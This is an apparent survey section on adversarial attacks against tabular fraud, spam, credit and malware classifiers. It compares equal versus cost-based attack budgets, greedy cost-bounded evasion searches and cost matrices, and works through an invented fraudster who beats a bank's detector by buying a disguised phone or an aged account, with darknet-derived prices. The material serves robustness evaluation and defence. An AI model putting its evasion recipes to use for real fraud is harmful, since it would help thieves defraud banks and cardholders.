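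For L∞, ‖w‖_q is the sum of the absolute weights, and for L1 it is the largest absolute weight. The cost formula holds because a dollar spent on feature i moves the score by |wᵢ|/cᵢ, so the attacker spends everything on the feature with the highest ratio. If every feature has the same unit cost, the cheapest flip costs that amount times the L1 distance, so L1 ranks linear models correctly.

The cost formula assumes that cost grows in proportion to the change and that each feature can move as far as the attack needs. The $10 attack on B moves feature 1 across its whole range. If feature 1 has only half its range left in a given record, the attacker must make up the difference with feature 2, and the cost rises to $105. The attack on A still costs $2.50.

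Chen and colleagues' experiment on Twitter spam shows a similar reversal. They trained ensembles of decision trees on 295,870 posts and attacked them with a method that finds the exact minimum-cost evasion. Cost in the table is the sum of the scaled changes, weighted 1 for negligible-cost changes, 2 for low-cost and 4 for medium-cost. High-cost changes are not allowed. Chen and colleagues trained the two cost-based models with wider ranges for lower-cost changes.

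| Training | Accuracy | False positives | Average L1 distance to evade | Average cost to evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| L∞, ε = 0.03 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.046 | 0.080 |
| L∞, ε = 0.05 | 94.51% | 7.27% | 0.062 | 0.133 |
| L∞, ε = 0.1 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.079 | 0.156 |
| Cost-based, model M1 | 98.24% | 2.05% | 0.032 | 0.099 |
| Cost-based, model M6 | 97.82% | 2.65% | 0.049 | 0.104 |

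M1 is weaker than the L∞ model trained with ε = 0.03 when measured by L1 distance but stronger when measured by cost, and it raises fewer than half as many false alarms. The ranking by cost depends on the weights. Under two of the three other sets of weights that Chen and colleagues tried, the L∞ model had the higher evasion cost.

### Unequal budgets derived from data

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, ran an early test of unequal budgets. They replaced the usual limit on the change δ, ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, with

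‖Ωδ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where Ω is a matrix that stretches or shrinks the permitted region. If Ω has entries only on its diagonal, feature i can move by up to ε/Ωᵢᵢ when it moves alone. They derived Ω in four ways:

- **Correlation.** The limit for each feature is proportional to the strength of its Pearson correlation with the label.
- **Shapley values.** These divide a model's output among its features, and features with larger shares get larger limits.
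- **Mahalanobis distance.** Ω comes from the covariance of the data, so changes that follow the usual relations between features can be larger. One version uses all the training data, and another only the class that the attacker wants to imitate.
- **Mask.** Only features that a known type of attack can alter may move.

With two features whose correlations with the label are 0.6 and 0.1, the first method gives limits of 0.61 and 0.10 for ε = 0.1.

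Erdemir and colleagues then used these regions for adversarial training. To make the comparison fair, they chose ε so that the average L2 size of the training changes was about the same for every method. They tested the networks on

- Windows malware, with 9,000 altered programs made by adding bytes to real files;
- malicious PDF files, with an attack that adds, removes and swaps objects in the file;
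- German credit applications, with 155 altered records;
- Twitter spam accounts, with an attack guided by a simpler model of the detector.

The table shows the share of attacks each network detected at a training size where the gap between equal and data-derived budgets was widest. The PDF test has only one reported size.

| Test (training size) | Ordinary training | Equal budget | Data-derived budgets |
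|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware (6.7) | 73.0% | 86.3% | 87.7–89.0% |
| PDF malware (1) | 11.1% | 87.4% | 92.9% |
| Credit (0.3) | 60.0% | 66.4% | 67.1–69.0% |
| Spam (0.3) | 17.5% | 58.3% | 65.0–69.4% |

The unequal budgets usually do better than the equal one, but often only slightly. The 2.6-point gap on credit amounts to about four of the 155 records. The credit network is also poor. Its clean accuracy was about 66% at this size, while approving everyone would be right for 70% of the applicants in the full dataset. On spam, the 11-point advantage at size 0.3 nearly disappears at 0.7, where the detection rate is 89.6% with the equal budget and between 89.1% and 90.7% with the others.

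The mask did much better on Windows malware. It detected 92.0% of the attacks at size 6.7 and 95.8% at size 25, compared with 88.4% for the equal budget and at most 89.7% for the data-derived budgets. Knowing which features the attack could alter helped more than any statistic computed from the data. However, the mask had an advantage because the team built it around the same kind of attack they used in the test.

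The spam network trained with the Mahalanobis budget also withstood standard attacks that ignore feature differences. At size 1, it detected 88.8% of DeepFool's attacks, while the network trained with the equal budget detected 53.2%. Part of the benefit may therefore come from stronger training in general rather than from a closer match to real attackers.

Erdemir and colleagues also certified their networks, which means proving that no change within a given region can alter the prediction. Over an equal region with ε = 0.3, they certified 34.7% of 1,000 spam accounts for the network trained with an equal budget and 43.0% for the one trained with the Mahalanobis budget. Over a Mahalanobis region, the figures were 80.2% and 81.3%. A second method takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of a record. The Mahalanobis network scored higher on this too, by 61.8% to 51.0% with equal noise and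 by 90.1% to 66.5% with noise shaped like the data for legitimate accounts.

These comparisons between networks are sound because both networks are evaluated over the same region. Erdemir and colleagues also conclude that unequal regions give better certification, which is harder to accept. By their formula, the correlation-based region contains the whole equal region with the same ε, so it should be harder to certify. Yet the certified share for the equal-budget network rose from 34.7% to 76.8%. The regions they compared must therefore have differed in scale as well as shape.

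### Why a feature's importance is not its cost

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, had used the same correlations for the opposite purpose. They imagine a loan applicant who enters false information and a bank expert who might notice. The expert looks hard at income and pays little attention to the number of pets, so the applicant should lie about the pets. Their attack, LowProFool, searches for the change r that minimises

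loss(x + r, target class) + λ‖v ⊙ r‖₂.

The first term falls as the record moves towards the attacker's target class. The second multiplies the change in each feature by an importance weight vⱼ, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The weights are proportional to the absolute Pearson correlation between each feature and the label, which is used to approximate the expert's attention.

The table compares LowProFool with DeepFool on four credit datasets, with LowProFool's result first in each cell.

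| Dataset | Success rate | Average L2 change | Average weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94% / 100% | 0.344 / 0.210 | 0.039 / 0.076 |
| Credit card default | 86% / 99.6% | 0.061 / 0.023 | 0.002 / 0.005 |
| Australian Credit | 97% / 100% | 0.710 / 0.500 | 0.210 / 0.263 |
| Lending Club | 94% / 99.6% | 0.124 / 0.107 | 0.014 / 0.024 |

LowProFool makes larger changes overall but puts more of them in features with low weights. Its lower weighted score is expected because the attack minimises that score. No expert examined the altered applications. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) used other measures and ranked LowProFool as the least subtle of three attacks without a fixed budget. Like FGSM and PGD, LowProFool tended to make large changes to features that normally vary little.

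LowProFool, by Ballet and colleagues, and the method by Erdemir and colleagues use the same statistic to set opposite budgets. If two features have correlations of 0.6 and 0.1, LowProFool penalises a change in the first six times as heavily as the same change in the second. Erdemir and colleagues let the first feature move six times as far as the second, because they argue that important features should have more room. FIGA, another attack mentioned by He and colleagues, is designed to alter the most influential features.

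None of these choices measures cost, which depends on what the attacker has to do to change a feature. Correlation describes how well the feature separated the classes in past data. According to Chen and colleagues, the words of a spam tweet predict spam well and are easy to change. An applicant's date of birth may be a poor predictor of repayment, but the applicant can't change it. Correlation also doesn't account for the direction of a change, and it has no direct meaning for unordered categories. Both research groups dropped such categories from their credit data, so neither could have tested anything like the $5 device switch.

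Importance weights can still be useful for modeling detection. If analysts check some fields more closely, an attacker who changes those fields is more likely to be caught, and that risk is one of the things that deter attackers.

### Is an equal budget a safe worst case?

A defender might accept that an equal budget is unrealistic and still use it as a worst-case bound. If a model withstands every change within ε, it also withstands the smaller set of changes that a real attacker can make.

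This reasoning is valid when the permitted region contains every change the attacker can afford. If costs grow in proportion to the change, an L∞ region meets this condition when ε is at least the attacker's budget divided by the lowest cost per unit. In the two-model example, $5 buys a change of 0.5 in feature 1, so ε has to be at least 0.5. Both models fail at that setting, even though model B is safe from a $5 attacker, so the bound is correct but useless for choosing between them. With ε = 0.1 or 0.2, the region leaves out affordable changes and no longer represents the worst case. For the bank, one cheap category change raises the necessary ε to 1, which doesn't limit the attacker's changes.

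Training a model to withstand such a large region reduces its accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with ε = 0.1 was the most expensive to evade, so a large equal budget can protect a model. But it wrongly flagged 12% of harmless posts, or about 8,500 of the 71,070 in the test set, compared with about 1,900 for M6. A defender who can accept that many false alarms may not need to know the attacker's costs.

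Two recent papers make more modest claims for the equal budget. *FraudBench* describes its L∞ budget of 0.1 as a first-order stress test and calls for future budgets based on money, profit and the attacker's costs. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* acknowledges that a proper case for realism must separate the features an attacker controls from those derived from other fields. An equal budget is reasonable for a stress test, as long as nobody reads the score as a forecast of what attackers will achieve.

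### Comparability and unknown costs

An equal budget is also easy to share, since any research group can set ε = 0.1 and compare results, though a published list of costs would be just as easy to share. An equal budget works well for comparing attack algorithms on the same model and data, because the algorithm that finds more errors within the same region is the better search method. It works less well for comparing models, as A and B show, and worse still across datasets. In *FraudBench*, an ε of 0.1 reduced an undefended network's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks fraud above legitimate payments, by 12.5% on one card-fraud dataset and by 99.1% on another. These figures don't show whether the second network is more fragile or whether 0.1 is a bigger change in that data.

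The harder objection is that nobody knows the true costs. Kireev and colleagues reply that the defender needs only a lower bound. If every change costs at least as much as the defender assumes, everything the attacker can afford lies within the region the defender tested. A worst-case budget works the same way, but here each feature has its own bound, so one feature that is cheap to change doesn't force a loose limit on all the others. They add that choosing ε for an Lp distance takes domain knowledge too. An equal budget is also an estimate of costs, since it assumes that every scaled unit costs the same.

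Rough cost estimates can be enough to rank models. In the two-model example, B is still safer as long as feature 2 costs more than $12.50 per unit, so the assumed $1,000 could be nearly 80 times too high without changing the order. When even rough prices are missing, Chen and colleagues' four categories are a coarser substitute.

If the defender sets lower bounds too high, the test misses attacks within the attacker's budget, and if they are far too low, the test becomes as loose as one with an equal budget. Using costs in training also requires care. When Chen and colleagues quadrupled the permitted ranges from the narrowest setting to the widest in one family of five models, the average cost of evasion fell from 0.099 to 0.034.

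### Does training on unrealistic attacks protect against realistic ones?

Training a model with an unrealistic budget could still be useful, even if testing with one is not. That would save a lot of time, because unrealistic examples are much faster to make. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports that PGD took 0.002 seconds to make one malware example, while AIMED, which alters a real program and checks that it still runs, took 45 seconds.

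They trained models on quick, unrealistic attacks and tested them against slow, realistic ones in three domains. For text, the unrealistic attack misspells words and the realistic one, TextFooler, replaces them with synonyms. For botnet traffic, the unrealistic attack is PGD and the realistic one is FENCE, which keeps related network features consistent. For malware, the unrealistic attack is PGD and the realistic one is AIMED. The table gives robust accuracy against the realistic attack.

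| Domain and dataset | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic attack | Trained on realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, Rotten Tomatoes | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Text, Tweet Offensive | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Text, AG News | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet, Neris | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

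Training on unrealistic examples protected botnet detectors fully, text classifiers partially and malware detectors hardly at all. None of the PGD examples used for botnet detection satisfied the constraints of network traffic, yet training on them protected the detector as well as training on FENCE examples did, and reduced its performance on unaltered traffic less.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing the altered records. They used cosine similarity to measure whether two attacks change a record in the same direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The average was between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnets, about 0.9 for text and 0.39 for malware. Both botnet attacks also made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. AIMED moved malware records much further than PGD did and mainly changed certain groups of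 features, while PGD changed nearly every feature.

Robust accuracy stayed flat when the number of unrealistic malware examples rose from 1,500 to 6,000, and when the text models were trained on unrealistic examples for 20 rounds instead of five. Training on another malware attack, MoEvA2, didn't help either. Its examples satisfied every rule the team had written down, but robust accuracy was 75.8%, slightly lower than with ordinary training.

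The malware detector was a random forest, which has no gradient for PGD to follow, so the team made the PGD examples on a separate neural network. That may have made them less effective for training, but it doesn't explain why MoEvA2, a genetic search that needs no gradients, failed.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) finds a similar gap in detectors that adapt as malware changes over time. Training against PGD didn't consistently protect them from MalGuise, an attack that alters a program while preserving its structure. A PGD budget of 8/255 in training protected them no more reliably than 2/255. Training against MalGuise gave no protection from PGD.

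Erdemir and colleagues show that equal-budget training can work against malware. It raised detection of padded Windows programs from 73% to as much as 90%, and of altered PDF files from 11% to 87%. Whether such training helps depends on the attack as well as the domain, and in each of these studies the researchers had to run the realistic attack to find out.

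## How can a budget be stated as the attacker's cost?

Kireev and colleagues replace the distance in the standard attack problem with the price of the changes. Their cost-bounded attacker has a budget of ε dollars and looks for any feasible record x′ that gets the wrong prediction for no more than that:

maximise 1[F(x′) ≠ y] over feasible x′, subject to c(x, x′) ≤ ε.

F(x′) is the predicted class, and the bracket equals 1 if that class is wrong and 0 otherwise. The cost function c gives the price of turning record x into x′. An ε of 10 now means the attacker can spend $10 on one record, however the data are scaled or encoded. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier example by Lowd and Meek, who in 2005 described attack cost as a weighted sum of feature changes.

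### What goes into the cost function

A cost function has to meet few conditions. It is never negative, and it is zero only when nothing changes. It can charge one price for going from a to b and another for going back. In their experiments, Kireev and colleagues also assume that the attacker pays for each feature separately, so the total is a sum:

c(x, x′) = Σᵢ cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

For a numeric feature, the simplest version has one price per unit for raising the value and another for lowering it:

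cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) = pᵢ⁺ · (increase in feature i) + pᵢ⁻ · (decrease in feature i)

In the invented bank example, p⁺ is high for account age because the fraudster has to buy someone else's old account, and p⁻ is close to zero because anyone can open a new one.

A categorical feature can have a separate price for each pair of old and new values. In their conference slides, Kireev and colleagues take a fraudulent payment of $267 and switch the card from Visa to MasterCard for $20, the email address from a university domain to Gmail for $0.50, and the billing country from Italy to the UK for $14. The attack costs $34.50 in total. Switches among four email domains cost $0.02, $0.50 or $6, depending on the pair.

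### A total budget compared with separate limits

Defences for decision trees often limit each feature separately and set no limit on the total. Chen and colleagues let feature j move anywhere in the interval

[xⱼ − lⱼ, xⱼ + hⱼ],

where lⱼ and hⱼ are wider for changes they rated as cheap. Separate limits suit decision trees because each split in a tree compares one feature with a threshold. To judge a split, the training algorithm only has to find the records close enough to the threshold to cross it. It then places each of these records on whichever side makes the split worse, and chooses the split with the best result under this treatment.

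Separate limits on each feature don't cap the attacker's total spending. If each of d features can move as far as B dollars would take it, an attacker who moves them all to their limits spends dB dollars, which may be far more than the attacker has. If the limits are tightened so that moving every feature to its limit costs B in total, the test misses an attacker who spends everything on one feature. For numeric features whose costs are proportional to the size of the change, the changes that B dollars can buy fill only 1/d! of the box defined by the wider limits, which is a sixth for three features and less than a three-millionth for ten.

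The gap can be large, as in the Twitter spam experiment. For their model M1, Chen and colleagues set the limits at 8% of a feature's range for negligible costs, 4% for low costs and 2% for medium costs. They weight these costs 1, 2 and 4, so moving any one feature to its limit costs 0.08, and moving all 25 costs up to 2.0. The cheapest successful attacks on M1 cost 0.099 on average, little more than moving one feature to its limit.

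Their headline result is a 10.6-fold increase in the cost of evasion, from 0.010 with ordinary training to 0.106 for model M2, whose limits are 1.5 times as wide as M1's. Part of this increase may come from model size, since the ordinary model had 30 trees with a maximum depth of 8, while M2 had 150 with a maximum depth of 24. The two equal-budget models that cost more to evade than M2 were as large as M2 but raised more false alarms.

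### A greedy search for affordable attacks

Gradient methods work poorly with dollar budgets because an attacker can't change a device or a payment card by a small amount. Kireev and colleagues use a graph search instead. Each feasible record is a point in the graph, and a line joins two records if they differ in exactly one feature. The line's length is the price of that change. Numeric features move between preset values.

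The search, which they call Universal Greedy, works as follows:

1. Start from the original record.
2. List the records that differ from the current one in a single feature and whose total cost, counted from the original, is within the budget.
3. Query the model on each of them and calculate the gain in score per dollar, (f(t) − f(v)) / c(v, t), where v is the current record, t is the candidate and f is the score for the class the attacker wants.
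4. Move to the candidate with the highest ratio. Stop if the model now predicts the wanted class, and otherwise return to step 2. The attack fails if no affordable candidate remains.

The attacker needs the model's scores but not its parameters. The budget does not count queries, so it understates the attacker's cost if a declined payment gets a stolen card blocked.

Suppose the invented bank gives the $200 payment a fraud score of 0.80 and accepts payments that score below 0.50. The fraudster has $30, wants to keep the amount at $200, and can't change the bank's risk score. The fraudster can pay for three changes: making the phone look like an iPhone, buying an account that is 730 days old, and buying one that is 1,095 days old.

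| Step | Change (invented prices) | Price | New fraud score | Drop per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Android to iPhone | $5 | 0.70 | 0.020 |
| 1 | Account age to 730 days | $20 | 0.60 | 0.010 |
| 1 | Account age to 1,095 days | $24 | 0.49 | 0.013 |
| 2 | Account age to 730 days | $20 | 0.48 | 0.011 |
| 2 | Account age to 1,095 days | $24 | 0.45 | 0.010 |

In step 1, the search selects the iPhone, which has the highest ratio. In step 2, with $5 already spent, it selects the 730-day account. The fraud score falls to 0.48, and the payment goes through at a total cost of $25.

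The oldest account alone would have been enough, for $24. The search missed it because it compares ratios one change at a time. If the fraudster had exactly $24, the search would still choose the iPhone first, leaving $19, and fail. A tester would then wrongly record the payment as safe from an attacker with $24.

### Where the prices came from

Kireev and colleagues tested on three datasets: TwitterBot, with more than 3,400 human and automated accounts; IEEE-CIS, with about 600,000 financial transactions; and HomeCredit, with about 300,000 loan applications. Their appendix lists these prices.

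| Dataset | Change | Price |
|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | likes or retweets per tweet | $0.025 |
| TwitterBot | tweets or replies by the account | $2 |
| IEEE-CIS | device type | $0.10 |
| IEEE-CIS | email domain | $0.20 |
| IEEE-CIS | type of payment card | $20 |
| HomeCredit | email, day or hour of application, and similar details | $0.10 |
| HomeCredit | income | $1 per extra $1 |
| HomeCredit | phone details | $10 |
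| HomeCredit | ownership, address, job or housing | $100 |
| HomeCredit | education, family status or children | $1,000 |
| HomeCredit | outside credit score | $10,000 per step |

Some of these are market prices. The $20 card price and the $10 SIM card price used for the phone details come from US darknet marketplaces, and the TwitterBot prices are estimates of what accounts cost on such markets. The others are judgements about invented scenarios. The $100 price is for papers that an applicant could change temporarily, for example by signing a car over to someone else and taking it back after the loan is approved. The $1,000 price is for forged documents such as a university diploma. Of the 28 changeable HomeCredit features, only the four phone details have a market price.

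The credit score shows how the framework handles a cost that isn't proportional to the change. In "piggybacking", someone with poor credit pays a person with good credit to share a credit account. Kireev and colleagues assume that each such deal moves the score halfway to its maximum of 1, which gives

cost = $10,000 × log₂((1 − x) / (1 − x′)).

One deal raises a score from 0.5 to 0.75 or from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first change is five times as large. Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.9375 takes three deals, or $30,000. The researchers acknowledge that nobody outside the credit agencies knows how the scores really respond.

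### What the attacks achieved

The targets were logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees and TabNet. The table shows the greedy search's average success rate across the three models, on records that the target model had classified correctly.

| Dataset | Smaller budget | Larger budget | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 45.3% ($10) | 56.6% ($30) | 68.2% |
| TwitterBot | 80.2% ($1,000) | 85.4% ($10,000) | 87.0% |

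The HomeCredit results appear only in a chart, which shows success rates of roughly 80% to 100% for budgets from $1 to $10,000. The chart leaves out logistic regression, which predicted no better than chance on this dataset.

In the IEEE-CIS price list, a new device and a new email domain cost $0.30 together, and the only other change costs $20. The 45.3% success rate with a $10 budget is therefore the rate for a 30-cent attack. An attacker with $30 can buy all three changes, so removing the limit should make no difference, and the 68.2% success rate without a limit looks like an error. When the researchers kept several candidates at each step instead of one, success without a limit was 56.0% with the best 10 and 56.5% with the best 100.

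Averages also hide large differences between models. On IEEE-CIS, the attack succeeded on nearly every test record against TabNet. Its success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model was only 62% accurate before the attack. A successful attack on the IEEE-CIS models earned the attacker about $10 to $125 on average after costs, with the most from TabNet. The HomeCredit averages of $400,000 to $600,000 are high because the calculation counts the whole loan as the attacker's gain.

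Kireev and colleagues compared the greedy search with projected gradient descent, which they adapted to weighted costs and categorical features. At every budget on IEEE-CIS, the greedy search fooled TabNet more often and at lower cost, although only the gradient attack used the model's internals. They caution that the two attacks can't be compared on fully equal terms. All three changeable IEEE-CIS features are categorical, which puts a gradient method at a disadvantage, but they report equivalent results on TwitterBot, where the features are numeric.

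They found the cheapest possible attack with uniform-cost search, which examines records in order of total cost and stops at the first success. Against TabNet, the greedy attacks cost 1.03 times the minimum on average. Across all models, the average was 1.8 times the minimum and the median was exactly the minimum, but a few attacks cost more than 100 times the minimum. Such outliers are possible because a card costs 100 times as much as an email address. IEEE-CIS is also an easy test for a greedy method because the attacker can change only three features. The HomeCredit applicant has 28, so a greedy search can miss many more combinations.

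### When the defender misjudges the budget

The greedy search takes one to ten seconds per record, which is too slow for adversarial training. For training, Kireev and colleagues therefore let categories take fractional values and charge

(price of the cheapest switch) × ½ × (L1 change in the one-hot columns).

A full switch has an L1 distance of 2, so the formula assigns it the lowest price, and half a switch costs half as much. The assigned price is never higher than the real one, so the training region includes every change the attacker can afford.

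Kireev and colleagues trained TabNet for one budget and attacked it using other budgets. The conference version of their paper gives each defended model's accuracy on unaltered data.

| IEEE-CIS training budget | Accuracy | HomeCredit training budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 77% | none | 68% |
| $1 | 73% | $10 | 68% |
| $3 | 72% | $100 | 67% |
| $10 | 69% | $1,000 | 67% |
| $30 | 66% | $4,000 | 63% |

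On both datasets, attackers had substantial success only when they spent more than the defender had planned for. An attacker with $1,000 made a high profit against a model trained to resist an attacker with $10.

Planning for too rich an attacker is also a mistake. A model that ignores every changeable feature is immune to these attacks and still reaches 68.5% on IEEE-CIS, so the model trained for a $30 budget is worse than deleting the three fields. On TwitterBot, deleting the changeable features lowers accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, and the researchers didn't train a defence there. On HomeCredit, deletion lowers accuracy to 55.6%, which leaves far more room for training to help.

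On IEEE-CIS, the model loses some accuracy without gaining protection against the attacker it was trained for. Under the price list, attackers with $1, $3 and $10 can afford exactly the same changes, yet accuracy falls from 73% to 69% as the training budget rises from $1 to $10. This is probably because training allows fractional changes to categories. After changing the device and email, a $10 attacker in training can spend the remaining money on 48.5% of a card switch, which no real attacker can do.

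### Ratings and proxies instead of prices

Many defenders have no market prices to consult. Expert ratings are one alternative. Chen and colleagues, for example, rate shortening the distance between a spammer's redirection servers as high-cost, because spammers run these servers on whatever hacked machines they can get and have little control over how far apart they are. But an attack that adds up costs needs numbers, and ratings only rank the changes. One of the team's four sets of weights makes a high-cost change impossible, while another makes it three times as costly as a negligible one.

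Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, avoid both prices and ratings. They consider the approach of Kireev and colleagues close to their own in concept, but want a cost that a program can derive for any dataset. CaFA, a white-box attack on neural networks, combines two measures. It limits how far any numeric feature can move relative to its range Rᵢ,

maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| / Rᵢ ≤ 1/30,

and within that limit it tries to change as few features as possible. A category change doesn't count towards the limit, only towards the number of changed features.

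The attack begins with gradient steps scaled to each feature's range. It chooses new categories using the sum of the gradients from all steps so far. After each success, it finds the feature that contributed least, freezes it at its original value and tries again, for up to 30 rounds. A last stage repairs records that break rules mined from the data.

At the invented bank, a limit of 1/30 allows changes of $333 in the amount and 122 days in account age, along with any switch of device. The attacker can therefore make the $5 iPhone switch even under a tight numeric limit. But a switch costing $5,000 would be treated the same way, and the numeric limit still gives each feature an equal budget. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, by Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), uses CaFA for its tabular tests and lists the attacker's limit only as an L∞ region.

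Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA on phishing, bank-marketing and census data with 10 to 13 features. Attacks that fooled the model and obeyed the mined rules changed 15% to 30% of the features on average, or roughly two to four. Freezing features cut the number of changes by up to half. Rival attacks either made larger changes, changed more features or seldom succeeded. The comparison of sizes is not very informative for two of the rivals, because the team ran them with a norm limit of 100, which barely restricts them.

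A small case study gives better evidence that the two measures relate to effort. The researchers tried to edit 11 real phishing pages by hand so that each matched its altered record. At best, about 55% of the pages then evaded the detector. One page needed a web address with one more character and one fewer digit, plus an email function hidden in code that never runs. The researchers observed that small limits kept them to minor edits of the address, while a drastic change might have required buying a new domain. They also observed that changing fewer features meant fewer kinds of work. They didn't record the hours or dollars spent, so the study can't show whether an attack within 1/30 generally takes little time or money.

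Other proxies come from the model itself. *Boundary on the Table*, by Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), measures the size of an attack as

d(x, x′)² = Σⱼ wⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²,

where wⱼ is the feature's absolute SHAP value, a common estimate of how much the feature contributed to the prediction. Changing an influential feature therefore counts as more expensive. Such a weight has the drawbacks of the correlation weights in LowProFool and adds another, because it depends on the model under test. If the bank retrains its detector to rely more heavily on the device type, the measured cost of switching devices goes up, while the fraudster still pays $5. If a model ignores a field completely, changing that field becomes free. Two models tested this way face attackers with different price lists, so their scores aren't comparable. Ranges and expert ratings are crude, but at least they stay the same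 from one model to the next.

### Is a lower bound on costs enough?

In symbols, the argument of Kireev and colleagues for using a lower bound is that if the assumed cost c̲ never exceeds the true cost c, then

c(x, x′) ≤ ε implies c̲(x, x′) ≤ ε,

so the tested region contains every affordable record. The logic is sound, but it needs more than low prices. The defender also has to know the most an attacker would spend, since a correct price list is no help against someone with 100 times the planned budget. And the test has to cover the whole region. A greedy search that finds nothing doesn't prove that nothing is there, as the fraudster with $24 shows.

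Prices also change. If every price falls by 90%, a $10 attacker can buy what used to cost $100, so a model that was safe against $10 is now known to be safe only against $1. Even if only the price of a stolen card dropped, from $20 to $9, a $10 attacker on IEEE-CIS could afford all three changes, and the average success rate against the undefended models would rise from 45% to about 57%. The defender therefore needs a lower bound that holds for as long as the model is in use, or has to repeat the test when prices change.

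Reusing a tool can lower the attacker's cost per record even when market prices stay the same. Software that disguises a phone might cost $50 once and work for 500 payments, or $0.10 per payment. A benchmark that attacks records one at a time and charges the full $50 to each would treat the disguise as unaffordable for an attacker with a budget of $10 per record.

Purchases that change several features at once are a more basic problem because they break the assumption that costs add up. Suppose someone sells the hypothetical fraudster a 730-day-old account with a history of iPhone logins for $22. Bought separately, the two changes cost $25. With a budget of $22, the fraudster can't get the payment through using any combination of separately priced changes, but can by buying the package. So even when each individual price is correct, their sum can be too high to serve as a lower bound on the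 attacker's cost.

In HomeCredit, adding up the costs of features probably counts some purchases more than once. Kireev and colleagues say they avoided features that depend on each other, but six of their features record whether an applicant's registered, home and work addresses are in different regions or cities. Four of the six involve the home address, so one false home address could change all four. The total would then be $400 for what may be a single $100 purchase.

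If a defender knows only that no purchase changing feature i costs less than cᵢ, one package might contain every change the attacker wants. The only safe lower bound on the total is then the largest of the individual prices:

c(x, x′) ≥ maxᵢ cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

Keeping this maximum within ε lets every feature change at once, each by as much as ε could buy for that feature alone. This again sets a separate limit for each feature. It is looser than a total budget, whose tighter limit is realistic only to the extent that attackers pay for each change separately. The looser test is therefore the right one when packages are common and the defender can't list them. If the defender knows which packages are on the market, the graph search can include each one as a single step with its own price, and the cost of an attack is then the price of the cheapest set of purchases that produces the altered record.

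## What is at stake in each change of predicted class?

Three sums of money are easy to confuse when an attacker gets past a fraud detector. In the previous section's example, a fraudster could make an Android phone look like an iPhone for $5, a price set by the market. Getting the $200 payment accepted cost at least $24, and that minimum can change whenever the bank retrains its detector. Once the payment goes through, the fraudster has $200 worth of goods and the bank may have to refund the cardholder. The $200 doesn't depend on how the fraudster fooled the detector. Robust accuracy leaves it out because it counts every change of predicted class as one error.

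### The cost matrix

*Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) proposed listing the harm of each change of predicted class in a cost matrix C, with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. The entry C(y, j) is the harm to the model's owner when an attacker alters a record of class y so that the model predicts class j. The entry is zero for correct predictions and for changes the owner doesn't mind. The idea comes from cost-sensitive learning, which weights ordinary errors in the same way, for example by treating a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm.

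Suppose the invented bank now classifies each payment as legitimate, card testing, or account takeover. In card testing, thieves make small payments to check that a stolen card works, while account takeover means a thief controls a customer's account. The bank declines card tests and freezes accounts that someone has taken over.

| True class (invented example) | Predicted legitimate | Predicted card testing | Predicted takeover |
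|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Card testing | $20 | 0 | 0 |
| Account takeover | $500 | $50 | 0 |

The first row is all zeros because a thief gains nothing from having a genuine payment blocked. False alarms still cost the bank money, but this matrix covers only the attacks the bank wants to resist. A bank that feared sabotage would put nonzero costs in that row too. Some papers, such as *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack, 2019), put the predicted class in the rows instead, so anyone copying costs between the two layouts has to transpose the matrix.

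Zhang and Evans derive two measures from the matrix. Both cover only records whose true class has at least one non-zero entry in its row. The cost-sensitive robust error is the share of these records that an attack can move into at least one harmful class. The robust cost also takes account of how harmful each class is:

robust cost = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ C(yᵢ, j) · 1[an attack can move record i into class j],

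where N is the number of records covered.

The inner sum adds the costs of all the harmful classes an attacker can reach. If an attacker could get a takeover classified as either a legitimate payment or a card test, the formula counts $550, even though the payment can have only one label. Using the highest reachable cost instead would give $500, the harm of the worst single attack.

### Equal robust accuracy, different harm

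Suppose the bank evaluates two detectors on 100 card tests and 100 takeovers. Both detectors classify all 200 payments correctly before the attack, and the attack can change each payment's predicted class to only one wrong class.

| Result of the attack (invented example) | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers accepted as legitimate | 30 | 0 |
| Takeovers mistaken for card tests | 0 | 10 |
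| Card tests accepted as legitimate | 10 | 30 |
| Robust accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Cost-sensitive robust error | 20% | 20% |
| Total harm | $15,200 | $1,100 |
| Robust cost per payment | $76 | $5.50 |

Detector A does almost 14 times as much harm as detector B, although both have the same robust accuracy. Their cost-sensitive robust error is also the same, because it records only whether a flip does any harm, not how much.

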